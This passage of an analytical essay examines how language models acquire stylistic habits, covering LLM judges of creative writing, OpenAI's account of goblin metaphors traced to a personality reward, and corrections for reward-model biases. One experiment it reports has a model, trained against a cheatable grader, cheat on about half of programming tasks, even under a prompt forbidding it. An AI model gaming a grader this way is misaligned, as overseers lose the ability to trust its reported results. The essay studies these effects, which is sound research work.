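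Heilig told AFP that the effect could pass from one version to the next because companies increasingly use models to judge each other's work. He did find it in successive versions, but any other cause that stayed the same from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 could also explain this, such as a collection of example stories that OpenAI kept using. A model that had learned, from whatever source, that dense imagery is good writing would probably both write such imagery and praise it, so its prose and its taste may have the same cause.

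Human raters are an obvious possible cause. The essay *LLMs Generate Kitsch* argues that the mass appeal of AI-generated art is "the successful result of RLHF training", which would mean that models learned to write this way because it pleases people. That seems right for a sentimental ending, but it explains less about nonsense such as a haemorrhaging corpus, because kitsch is usually easy to understand.

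Heavy imagery in OpenAI's models also predates GPT-5. For *Dark & Stormy* (2025), researchers had models imitate entries to the Bulwer-Lytton Fiction Contest, in which people compete to write the worst opening sentence of a novel. The models, including OpenAI's earlier GPT-4.1, exaggerated simile, metaphor and onomatopoeia (words that imitate sounds). Some excess is expected because the task invites purple prose, and a sentence can have too many similes even when they all make sense.

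Researchers can get stronger evidence about a cause when they can search the training data. For example, Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, found the stock words in AI stories, such as "Elias" and "lighthouse", in preference data that all current models have probably used. This is still a correlation, and retraining without those data would be a better test, but it identifies a particular set of examples that could have taught the models these words. Heilig had no way of identifying such examples for GPT-5.

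### How well models judge creative writing

Heilig's hypothesis is more plausible if language models are poor judges of creative writing in general. Ying, Li and colleagues (*Beyond Correctness*, 2026) built a benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, to measure this. They had 20 models respond to prompts in eight genres, from fiction and poetry to advertising, and removed responses with serious errors. Trained annotators then scored the rest for creative quality from 0 to 3. The benchmark includes a pair of responses only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better and the scores differed by at least one point.

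The table shows how often each evaluator preferred the response that the annotators had scored higher. Guessing would give 50%. Developers trained the generative reward models to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

| Evaluators | 600 Chinese pairs: average (range) | 1,200 English pairs: average (range) |
|---|---|---|
| Four standard reward models | 53.1% (51.2–55.6%) | 52.3% (46.8–62.6%) |
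| Three generative reward models | 62.1% (50.3–73.3%) | 67.0% (56.8–81.8%) |
| Fourteen LLM judges | 52.0% (42.0–62.7%) | 55.5% (46.4–68.7%) |

The six results for generative reward models average about 65%. The 81.8% given for these models in the paper's abstract is one model's result in English.

The standard reward models and the judges averaged close to 50%, which Ying and colleagues describe as no better than chance, but some individual evaluators did differ from chance. Random guessing on 1,200 pairs would score between 47% and 53% about 95% of the time, so the best standard reward model, at 62.6%, had learned something about what the annotators liked. On 600 pairs the range is 46% to 54%, and OpenAI's o3 scored 42.0%. It tended to prefer the Chinese responses that the annotators liked less, so tuning a model on its verdicts would push that model slightly away from the annotators' taste.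 The judges with reasoning features were no more accurate than the others, which agrees with Heilig's finding that reasoning didn't help.

Some of the details are shaky. Two of the standard reward models, from different developers, have almost identical English results in all eight genres, which looks like a copying error. The paper also emphasizes how much accuracy varies by genre, with one reward model at 18.2% on Chinese poetry and another at 81.8%. These are 2 and 9 correct answers out of 11, so they are very weak evidence about performance on poetry. The two responses in each pair are supposed to match in length, yet the preferred English responses varied in length about three times as much as the rejected ones (standard deviations of 1,802 and 593), which can't happen if the lengths in each pair are nearly equal.

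The annotators' guidelines also listed inappropriately technical vocabulary, such as "quantum" outside a scientific context, as a sign of formulaic writing. Heilig's cryptographic hash in a street scene would presumably count. The LLM judges didn't have these guidelines. They were prompted to choose by creativity, style and emotional resonance, so part of their disagreement with the annotators may come from the different instructions. Because Ying and colleagues filtered out incoherent responses, their benchmark can't show whether judges like nonsense, but it does show that most of these judges would give a model little useful guidance about literary quality.

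People and models may also rate creativity by different criteria. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 short stories that people had posted on Reddit and 100 that five recent models had written. They had 115 people and Llama 3.3 70B rate the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities, with the authorship hidden from both.

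| Quality | People: human stories | People: AI stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |

People saw no significant difference in creativity, originality or surprise. The judge gave every AI story full marks for creativity and originality, so those scores can't separate good AI stories from bad ones and would give a developer no training signal for either quality.

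Tutone and colleagues also compared how the judge and the people ranked the human stories. They used Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. It was 0.01 for surprise. The highest value was 0.31, for elaboration, which covers detail and development.

Each story had only about two human ratings, and the judge gave most stories a 4 or a 5, so even a good judge would have had a low $\tau$. But these limits applied to elaboration too, and the judge's scores varied less for elaboration than for surprise. The judge therefore seems to have recognized detail much better than surprise, unless people agree less about what is surprising. The judge's creativity scores correlated most strongly with its elaboration scores and not at all with its surprise scores, whereas a person's creativity scores correlated with novelty, originality and surprise.

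Tutone and colleagues report a result that doesn't fit easily with Heilig's. They measured each story's perplexity, which is how unpredictable its words are to a language model. The judge gave stories with higher perplexity lower scores on all eleven qualities, including surprise. If GPT judged in the same way, it should have marked down a phrase as unpredictable as "haemorrhaged through cryptographic hash". GPT and Llama may score text differently, or literary-sounding words may raise a score by more than their unpredictability lowers it. Human readers may notice weak connections, since they gave slightly lower marks for fluency and effectiveness to AI stories whose sentences were further apart in meaning.

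Other studies also find LLM judges unreliable, but not always biased towards AI writing. In *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked an LLM judge to score the setting, logic, development and originality of story plots from 1 to 5. It preferred the human plots, which averaged 2.69, to the generated ones, which averaged 2.02. This may be partly because the judge had specific criteria such as logic, and partly because plot summaries contain little imagery for a judge to reward. Lu and colleagues also report only the best of several configurations they tried. They found that LLM judges gave consistent verdicts across three runs only 40% of the time. *Literary Language Mashup* (2026) compared models with human judges of very short fiction and concluded that the models could offer a first opinion but couldn't replace the people.

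### Human blind spots and deliberate obscurity

Shevlin agrees that nonsense can bypass a model's judgment, but doubts that people are very different, because he thinks almost every form of intelligence has biases and blind spots. The essay *LLMs Are Revealing How Low the Bar Is* describes a case that supports him. A short story full of "word salad" won a prize, and the judges praised its "lyrical precision". Some readers suspected a language model, but the essay points out that people write incoherent metaphors too, and describes the award as more puzzling than the question of who wrote the story.

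If human judges share this taste, Heilig's hypothesis is less needed to explain GPT-5's style, because ordinary human ratings could also have taught it to write this way. But people disagree about what is bad, as the two readers of "rather than" did, so some individual errors may cancel out across a large group of raters. A single judge model makes the same error on every response it scores, and the policy can learn to exploit it.

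A defender of the models could also say that the ratings aren't mistaken, because literature is often obscure on purpose. Readers accept this. In *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025), Czech readers rated how much sense poems made. Modern poems by people averaged 1.61 and nonsense poems by people 1.71, a difference that could be due to chance. AI-written nonsense poems seemed to make more sense than either. The readers found the modern poems more serious than the nonsense ones, though. Being unable to paraphrase a poem doesn't show that it is bad, and the same is true of an image in GPT-5's fiction.

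Knowing who wrote a text also affects how charitably people read it. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) found that evaluators could reverse their opinion of the same stylistic feature depending on whether the text was labeled as written by a person or an AI. AI evaluators did this more than people did. Critics who know that GPT-5 wrote a literary image may therefore dismiss it faster than if a poet had written it.

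This defence is harder to apply to Heilig's test phrases. He drew the added words from categories, so another word from the same category could have replaced "hash". A judge that rates the result highly would presumably rate many other combinations highly too. Even if some of them worked as poetry, its ratings couldn't help a model learn which ones.

Bajohr (2026), in *Probabilistische Intuition*, shows how easily a model can claim ambiguity where there is none. In a 1978 panel of the comic strip *Nancy*, Sluggo holds up a tin of bait, apparently answering a question about his new job in a fishing shop, and says "They pay me in woims". "Woims" is "worms" in a Bronx accent. A largely machine-written blog post from 2023 missed the joke and speculated at length about what the word might mean, including a blend of "warm" and "coins". It then cited the novelist Umberto Eco to argue that the ambiguity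 lets readers connect the word with their own struggles over work and identity. The same argument could be made about any other word the model misinterpreted.

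## How OpenAI's models came to mention goblins

Heilig could only guess which training signal lay behind GPT-5's metaphors, but OpenAI searched for the signal behind one family of metaphors in later versions. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, April 29, 2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors, and traces much of the habit to one reward.

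A goblin metaphor can be coherent. Suppose a website keeps showing an outdated page, and a chatbot blames "a little goblin in the cache that keeps handing you yesterday's copy". The reader learns that the fault is small, hidden and annoying, and could easily paraphrase the sentence, which nobody could do with "the quiet grammar of the crumb". OpenAI likewise grants that a single "little goblin" might be harmless or even charming. The goblins become a problem when they appear in answer after answer. Wu and colleagues define a verbal tic as a recurrent expression only weakly tied to what the text needs at that point, and they look for tics across many comparable contexts because raw frequency isn't enough to identify them. The goblins are therefore better evidence about how a reward spreads a habit than about coherence.

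### From GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4

After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked it for specific verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the check. They found that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time. OpenAI acknowledges that the habit may have begun earlier.

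The rise was much larger with GPT-5.4. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and the one called Nerdy used a system prompt (instructions the model receives before the conversation) to make the model an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor". Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, Nerdy responses mentioned "goblin" about 78 times as often as other responses.

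PC Gamer's *'Where the goblins came from'* gives the changes for each personality from one of OpenAI's charts.

| Personality | Mentions of "goblin" in GPT-5.4 compared with GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|
| Nerdy | +3,881% |
| Quirky | +737% |
| Friendly | +265% |
| Default | +64% |
| Efficient and Professional | Fell |

OpenAI argues that a trend picked up from the internet would have spread more evenly. A prompt that asks for playful language will produce some mentions of goblins by itself, and the company accepts that this is part of the explanation. But unless OpenAI rewrote the prompt between the two models, the prompt can't explain a fortyfold rise from one to the other, so something in the training must have changed.

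### The reward audit

OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with either word higher in 76.2% of the datasets audited.

Comparing outputs for the same task controls for differences between tasks. Answers to questions about fantasy games, for instance, might mention goblins more often and also score higher. A comparison across tasks would then link goblins to high scores even if mentioning them did not raise the reward.

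The audit did not hold the rest of the output fixed. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and the reward was meant to encourage playfulness. Replacing "goblin" with "bug" and scoring the answer again would separate the word's effect on the score from that of the tone, but OpenAI reports no such comparisons. The distinction may make little difference to the trained model, because a score for the whole output reinforces the goblin along with everything else, as with the empty clause in the bread example.

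OpenAI gives neither the number of datasets nor the size of the difference in scores. The smallest number of datasets that could produce 76.2% is 21, with outputs that mention the creatures scoring higher in 16. If the datasets were independent and the reward favored neither kind of output, a result at least that high would occur about 1.3% of the time. This would be weak evidence if Codex had picked the most suspicious of dozens of rewards, but the usage figures had already pointed to the Nerdy personality.

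A weak preference could have been enough. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the illustrative value used in the earlier examples, a judge who chose the output with the goblin 59% of the time would produce a fortyfold rise.

Despite these gaps, the audit is stronger evidence than the counts of contrasts in public preference data, because OpenAI examined a reward it had used, on outputs from the training itself.

### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

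OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present. According to the formula for the ideal policy, this should have had no effect on answers to other prompts, because the formula treats each prompt $x$ separately. In practice, the model uses the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes goblins more likely under the Nerdy prompt can make them more likely under other prompts too, and nothing in the Nerdy reward corrects this.

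To check for such transfer, OpenAI tracked how often goblins appeared in outputs with and without the Nerdy prompt during training. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. For example, if the rate had risen from 1% to 3% with the prompt, it might have risen from 0.02% to 0.06% without it.

The figures from ChatGPT's users fit this less well. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, mentions of goblins rose fortyfold under Nerdy but only 1.6-fold under Default. Perhaps the two comparisons cover different stretches of training, or some other reward kept such mentions rare in ordinary answers. OpenAI doesn't discuss the discrepancy.

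The company also describes a slower route, through the examples that it used for supervised fine-tuning:

1. A reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded outputs contain a goblin.
3. Goblins become more common in the outputs that the model generates during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those outputs as SFT examples.
5. Imitating the examples makes the model more likely still to mention goblins.

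A search of GPT-5.5's SFT data found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin". It also showed that "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become verbal tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

The last step requires more than imitation, which would only keep the share of goblin mentions about the same. If 2% of a model's outputs mention a goblin and developers train a new model on a random sample of them, a new model that imitates the sample well will also mention one about 2% of the time. The share grows if outputs that mention goblins are more likely to be selected. For example, if they have 1.5 times the odds of other outputs of getting into the SFT data, the share rises to about 3% after one round, 4.4% after two and 6.4% after three.

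Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested loops of this kind in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave small models a trait, such as superstitious optimism, then trained each new model on text from the one before. With SFT on unselected outputs, the trait usually held steady or faded. The exceptions were sensitive to small changes in the setup. In one case, optimism grew when the researchers started from 24 examples but almost vanished when they started from 26.

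With DPO, by contrast, traits often grew round after round when Roe and colleagues trained the model to prefer its own latest outputs to the original model's and continued from the latest weights each time. When they restarted from the original model in every round, the growth mostly stopped. Reused SFT data can therefore probably preserve goblin mentions from one model to the next, but a steady increase seems to need a preference that keeps favoring them. Responses also tended to become less coherent where a trait grew, and one optimistic model ended up answering mostly in lucky emojis.

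### Teaching small models to mention goblins

OpenAI's account led Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) to run a controlled experiment. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, they taught Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B to mention goblins by fine-tuning them on answers that all mentioned a goblin. They repeated the training under different system prompts, then tested each model under system prompts it hadn't trained with.

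Some of the training answers show what a goblin does to coherence when it has no business being there. Someone asks what time it is in Perth, and the answer passes on "the ancient wisdom of the goblins" that time is never quite what it seems. (The model that wrote these answers had instructions to include a goblin every time.)

After training under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", Qwen mentioned goblins in 56% of its answers under that prompt and in 39% under others, so the habit spread widely. Training under the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt produced a much narrower habit. The rate of goblin mentions was 62 percentage points higher under that prompt than under the others.

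The model's earlier training changed this result. In another test, Zhao and colleagues first trained the model to mention goblins with no system prompt, then repeated the training under a specific one. The table shows the share of answers that mentioned a goblin, averaged over three specific prompts.

| Goblin training | Under the specific prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With no system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
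| Under the specific prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| With no system prompt, then under the specific prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

On its own, training under the specific prompt had almost no effect under other prompts. After the earlier training, the same training raised the rate under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. These results fit OpenAI's slower route well, because further training of a personality could have spread goblins more easily once they had entered the ordinary SFT data. The results give less support to direct transfer from the Nerdy prompt.

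But Zhao and colleagues taught a model to mention goblins by imitation, while OpenAI's reward worked through reinforcement learning, which may spread habits differently. In a separate experiment, they used reinforcement learning to train Qwen on programming tasks with a grader it could cheat. The model cheated on 50% of tasks under its training prompt and on 42% to 55% under three other prompts, one of which forbade cheating. The training prompt described an expert programmer, which is much closer to an ordinary assistant than a nerdy mentor is. The closest match to OpenAI's case would be a style reward under an eccentric prompt, and that remains untested.

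Zhao and colleagues largely prevented the spread by adding a KL penalty that kept Qwen close to its original behaviour when it had no system prompt. Its goblin rate under other prompts fell from 39% to 4.5%, while the rate under the training prompt rose slightly, to 61%.

### The remedies, and why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. The drop is poor evidence about the reward, because retiring the personality also removed its prompt and the responses that contained two-thirds of the goblin mentions. For future training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered out examples containing creature words.

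This came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. The released version never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more than GPT-5.4 did. By then the habit no longer depended on the prompt. Employees who tested the model in Codex noticed the goblins immediately. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki asked it to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something that looked more like a goblin.

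As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed Codex not to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query". The Nerdy reward evidently lacked such a test of relevance. PC Gamer calls this kind of fix a band-aid, which was true for GPT-5.5 because the instruction didn't change the model's weights. OpenAI also published a command for users who wanted the goblin references back.

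People already knew about the quirk when OpenAI explained it. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that earlier the same week, the company had posted Codex's prompt on GitHub, including two instances of the ban on mentioning creatures. OpenAI blamed its own reward, which is unflattering, but it chose which figures to release, and outsiders can't check them against the training records.

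The main thing missing from OpenAI's account is a controlled comparison of models retrained with and without the Nerdy reward. OpenAI also published no counts from a model trained after the reward was removed, and its account doesn't explain why the reward came to favour creatures over, say, robots or wizards.

### Habits at other developers

Other developers have published less about where their models' habits come from. Noqta's *Anthropic Explains Why Claude Keeps Telling Users to Go to Sleep* (May 2026) reported that Claude had been urging people to go to bed, sometimes at 10:47 in the morning. Sam McAllister of Anthropic called this a "character tic", and the report ties it to an instruction about users' wellbeing. Mentioning sleep makes sense at two in the morning, but Claude had apparently come to do it out of habit at other hours. This is a partial explanation, and the report mentions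 no comparison of rewards or training data.

Some users think Claude often uses the word "genuinely" because it learned the word from a long document Anthropic wrote about the character it wants Claude to have. Simon Willison quotes an employee confirming that the company trained Claude on the document, including in supervised learning. Its opening paragraph describes Anthropic as a company that "genuinely believes" AI may be dangerous. But an earlier version of Claude might have helped write the document, and could have introduced the word itself. An audit like OpenAI's could help show which happened, as could counting how often the word appears in the output of Claude versions that predate the document.

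Meta has described precautions against such habits, without tracing any one of them to its source. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained 15 generations of chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta filtered preference pairs by the difference in length and number of emojis, so that the reward model would not learn to favour length or emojis for their own sake. It also asked annotators whether a response was "templated", meaning it repeated a pattern or phrase found in other responses or conversations. A score for a single response can't capture that repetition, although an annotator who sees one conversation at a time has to remember the phrase from earlier ones to notice it.

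## Attempts to remove one feature at a time

Trying to fix a habit can also test what caused it. If the cause is a reward model's bonus for some feature, removing the bonus and tuning again should weaken the habit. Deleting a phrase from a model's output is weaker evidence about the cause, because that works wherever the phrase came from. Developers usually correct one feature at a time, as OpenAI did when it filtered creature words from its training data, and a correction may also change features that nobody is measuring.

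*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth et al., May 2026) argues that penalizing one feature often shifts optimization onto correlated features. For example, a length penalty shortens answers, but it may also make the policy sound more confident, because removing hedges saves words.

### Two correlated features

A simplified version of their model has two features, length and expressed confidence. Both are measured in standard deviations from the reference policy's average, and in the reference policy's responses they have a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. The reward model adds $a$ for each standard deviation of length and $b$ for each standard deviation of confidence. The ideal policy then has these averages:

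$$\text{length} = \frac{a + \rho\, b}{\beta} \qquad\qquad \text{confidence} = \frac{b + \rho\, a}{\beta}$$

The length bonus also shifts average confidence by $\rho a/\beta$, so removing the bonus undoes that shift. The table shows the results when $a$, $b$ and $\beta$ are all 0.1.

| Correlation | Length, before and after | Confidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0.5, 1.0 |
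| 0 | 1.0, 0 | 1.0, 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 1.5, 1.0 |

In the first row, long answers tend to be less confident, so the length bonus had been limiting confidence. Removing the bonus doubles the drift toward confidence and leaves the answers shorter than the reference policy's, although nothing rewards brevity directly. In the last row, confidence falls, which would be a welcome side effect. Lamparth and colleagues count both changes as redirection.

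Correcting the length bias in this example exposes a second bias that the first had partly cancelled, so "redirection" is a slightly misleading word for it. The bonus for confidence is 0.1 throughout, and the final average is what it would have been if the reward model had never favoured length.

The paper's formal condition compares the ideal policies before and after the correction on their average true quality and on the average of each of the other unwanted features.

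| True quality | Other unwanted features stay the same | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no benchmark that scores a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if it has access to true quality. The three rows in the example differ only in their reference policy. They have the same reward model and the same correction, so a fixed benchmark would give the same results for each.

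They also prove that measuring the two policies' own outputs is enough to tell the outcomes apart. This is less surprising, since those measurements define the outcomes, and the result applies only to features that someone thought to measure. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed included enough evidence to rule out substitution, and 13 included no measurement of the tuned policy's quality.

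### A length penalty that cost accuracy

To test the argument, the team tuned Llama 3.2 3B Instruct by reinforcement learning against a Skywork reward model, subtracting $\lambda$ points from the reward for every 100 tokens. They trained four copies at each of three values of $\lambda$. TriviaQA consists of factual questions that the model answers in its own words, and MMLU questions are multiple-choice.

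| | Before training | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average response, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |

Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence about where they started, so the penalty caused the harm. It is less clear whether the harm came from substitution. From $\lambda = 0$ to $\lambda = 8$, TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points while stated confidence rose by only 4, widening the gap between them by 19 points. The accuracy estimate at $\lambda = 8$ is also imprecise, with a 95% interval from 29% to 52%.

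Lamparth and colleagues didn't directly test whether the reward favoured confidence in the policy's outputs, or whether the policy refused more questions. Something else about very short answers may have made them less accurate.

The strength of the penalty may matter too. At $\lambda = 4$, responses were about as long as before training, and neither confidence nor accuracy clearly changed. At $\lambda = 8$, responses were much shorter than before training. In the two-feature example with a correlation of −0.5, subtracting twice the original length bonus would raise average confidence to 1.5. The paper attributes the unclear results at $\lambda = 4$ to having only four runs, which is plausible. But a penalty could also be fairly harmless until it makes answers shorter than the model would otherwise write.

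A length penalty might also affect flattery. The team examined 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so favouring short answers might also favour flattering ones. In the training experiment, however, the model did not become clearly more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user questioned it.

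### Corrections to the reward

An early correction for DPO came from Park and colleagues in 2024. It adds a length term to the loss for each training pair:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)} + \alpha\big(|y_w| - |y_l|\big)\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the winning response, $y_l$ is the losing one, and $|y|$ is a response's length. If $\alpha$ is 0.01 and the winner is 100 tokens longer, the last term equals 1. By itself, this predicts the winner with 73% probability, so the policy has less to learn from the pair. Lamparth and colleagues note that, at the ideal solution, the method amounts to subtracting $\alpha$ from the reward for every token. It would therefore penalize each token of the useful advice about thawing milk as much as each token of the padding after it.

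Another correction fits a curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the reward. Lamparth and colleagues tested this on five reward models, using each to pick the best of 64 responses. The correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all the responses. But picking the best response only requires comparing answers to the same prompt, and among those the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. Three of the reward models went from scoring longer answers higher to scoring shorter ones higher. The responses picked with the corrected models won between 48% and 51% of length-adjusted comparisons with those picked with the original models.

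A method from *One Bias After Another* did better. It removes the direction in a reward model's internal state that separates long answers from short ones. With this correction, four of the five models picked slightly better answers and one picked worse ones. Three of the people who ran this test had also helped develop the method.

Bharadwaj and colleagues change the training data instead, using counterfactual data augmentation. To teach a reward model to score vague responses lower, they take existing pairs in which neither response is vague and have GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to make it vague. They keep the original preference labels and train the reward model further on these pairs and some ordinary ones.

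The reward models' disagreement with people fell by 23 percentage points for vagueness, 17 for jargon and 3 for length, but rose by 5 for structure and 4 for sycophancy. Their accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed.

The design of the added pairs probably explains why the method overcorrected. In every added pair, the feature appears only in the loser, which was already the worse response, so the reward model can learn that the feature is always bad. This is nearly true of vagueness, but people often like lists, and the added pairs contain no helpful ones. Applying the same method to "not X but Y" would probably teach a reward model to penalize necessary contrasts too.

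### Gains on hard items and losses on easy ones

Two methods from 2026 try to correct several features together. In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) adjust the reward model without retraining it. They find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with features such as length, bold text or exclamation marks, and hold those neurons at their median values whenever the model scores a response. This affects fewer than 2% of the neurons.

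In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) change how much each training pair counts. They sample many slightly altered copies of a trained reward model and record how the errors on each training pair vary with the errors on a benchmark. If the two tend to rise and fall together, giving the pair more weight should reduce the benchmark errors. They use these relationships to calculate weights that should move the benchmark results in a chosen direction, then retrain the model.

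Both groups tested their methods on RM-Bench, which has correct and incorrect answers in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The correct answer has a more elaborate style than the incorrect one in Easy items, the same style in Normal items, and a plainer style in Hard items. A reward model that ignored style would have about the same accuracy on Easy, Normal, and Hard items.

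| Reward model and correction | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, uncorrected | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% |
| GRM, length curve subtracted | 69.5% | 70.2% | 67.0% |
| GRM, neurons held at median | 86.2% | 71.9% | 47.6% |
| FsfairX, uncorrected | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX, length curve subtracted | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% |
| FsfairX, neurons held at median | 89.0% | 75.7% | 49.0% |
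| Gemma 2 9B, uncorrected | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B, patterning | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% |

Patterning raised accuracy on Hard items by 14 points and lowered it on Easy items by 14, which shrank the gap between them from 45 points to 17. The loss on Easy items was deliberate, because a model that favours elaborate style gets many of them right for the wrong reason. Subtracting a length curve nearly closed the gap for GRM, but it left FsfairX 20 points more accurate on Hard items than on Easy ones. Holding neurons at their medians avoided large losses, mainly because it had little effect.

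Accuracy on Normal items, where style can't help, changed by at most 1.6 points. The corrections changed which style the reward models scored higher but made them little better at judging content. That is discouraging for efforts to remove loose constructions, because whether a contrast or a trailing clause belongs depends on the text's meaning.

As a side effect, patterning also made the reward model much worse on safety-related prompts that a chatbot should answer. Because the method gives every training pair its own weight, the team could trace most of this decline to a small class of pairs and confirm it experimentally. A more detailed target, which treated subjects such as chat and code separately, raised the score on Hard items by 10 points but lowered it by 6 on Easy ones and by 4 on another benchmark, RewardBench 2.

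### Does the habit shrink when the bonus does?

Shinoda and colleagues also used the reward models to choose preference pairs for DPO, which tests fairly directly whether the reward caused the longer answers. The table shows the average length, in characters, of the tuned models' answers on AlpacaEval.

| Source of the preference pairs | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 1,968 | 1,507 |
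| FsfairX, uncorrected | 2,368 | 1,931 |
| FsfairX, length curve subtracted | 1,929 | 1,522 |
| GRM, uncorrected | 2,193 | 1,779 |
| GRM, length curve subtracted | 2,119 | 1,659 |

With FsfairX, DPO made the average answer about 400 characters longer for both models, and the correction eliminated this growth. With GRM, the correction reduced the growth by a third for Llama and by 44% for Gemma.

The prompts, starting models and training method were the same, so this is good evidence that the reward's bias towards length caused much of the growth. However, the corrected FsfairX favoured plainer answers, so a length-neutral reward might have left some growth. The result also doesn't explain the length that the models' answers already had before this round of DPO.

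Holding neurons at their medians raised the length-adjusted win rate for Llama with GRM from 37.5% to 41.9%. It hardly changed the length of the answers, so the improvement didn't come from shorter answers.

### Suppressing phrases in the writing model

In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) target the model that writes and leave the reward unchanged. They compare about 2,000 of a model's stories with human writing and list the phrases it overuses most. Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" about 85,000 times as often as people did.

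Their sampler checks for the listed phrases as the model generates text. When one appears, the sampler returns to the phrase's first token, multiplies that token's probability by $10^{-10s}$, and draws again. $s$ ranges from 0, which has no effect, to 1, which is effectively a ban. The list can include patterns as well as fixed phrases. In tests on Qwen3-4B, the sampler removed every "not X, but Y" that its search pattern could detect.

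Backtracking cut the writing speed by 69% with a list of 1,000 phrases and by 96% with a list of 8,000. Because of this slowdown, final token preference optimization (FTPO) trains the suppression into the model. Each time the sampler interrupts a phrase, it saves the text so far, the rejected token and several acceptable alternatives. Training raises the alternatives' scores above the rejected token's, stops once they lead by a set margin, and holds the other tokens near their original scores. This avoids the credit assignment problem, because the signal applies only where the phrase begins.

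| Gemma 3 12B, list of 2,000 phrases | Uses removed | Writing quality | Long stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 |
| FTPO | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 |
| DPO on the same pairs | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 |

In a separate test without the margin, FTPO removed 98% of uses, but the writing score fell to 19.6. Language models gave all of these quality scores, so the scores are better evidence that FTPO avoids gross damage than that the replacement text makes sense.

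Boggia tried two simpler remedies for "not X, but Y" and related forms in Italian. A one-line instruction reduced them by between half and nearly three-quarters. An adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on example texts, removed them almost entirely. Boggia adjusted the strength of the adapter's effect to bring the model back to the human rate.

These results show that a model can write well enough without the phrases, but not whether the habit of using them comes from pretraining or preference tuning. An adapter could suppress it equally well in either case.

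### Useful contrasts and replacement phrases

Banning a form removes its good uses along with its bad ones. In Peng and colleagues' sample of Chinese answers, 46% of the contrasts were substantive, so a complete ban would delete nearly as many useful contrasts as unneeded or defective ones.

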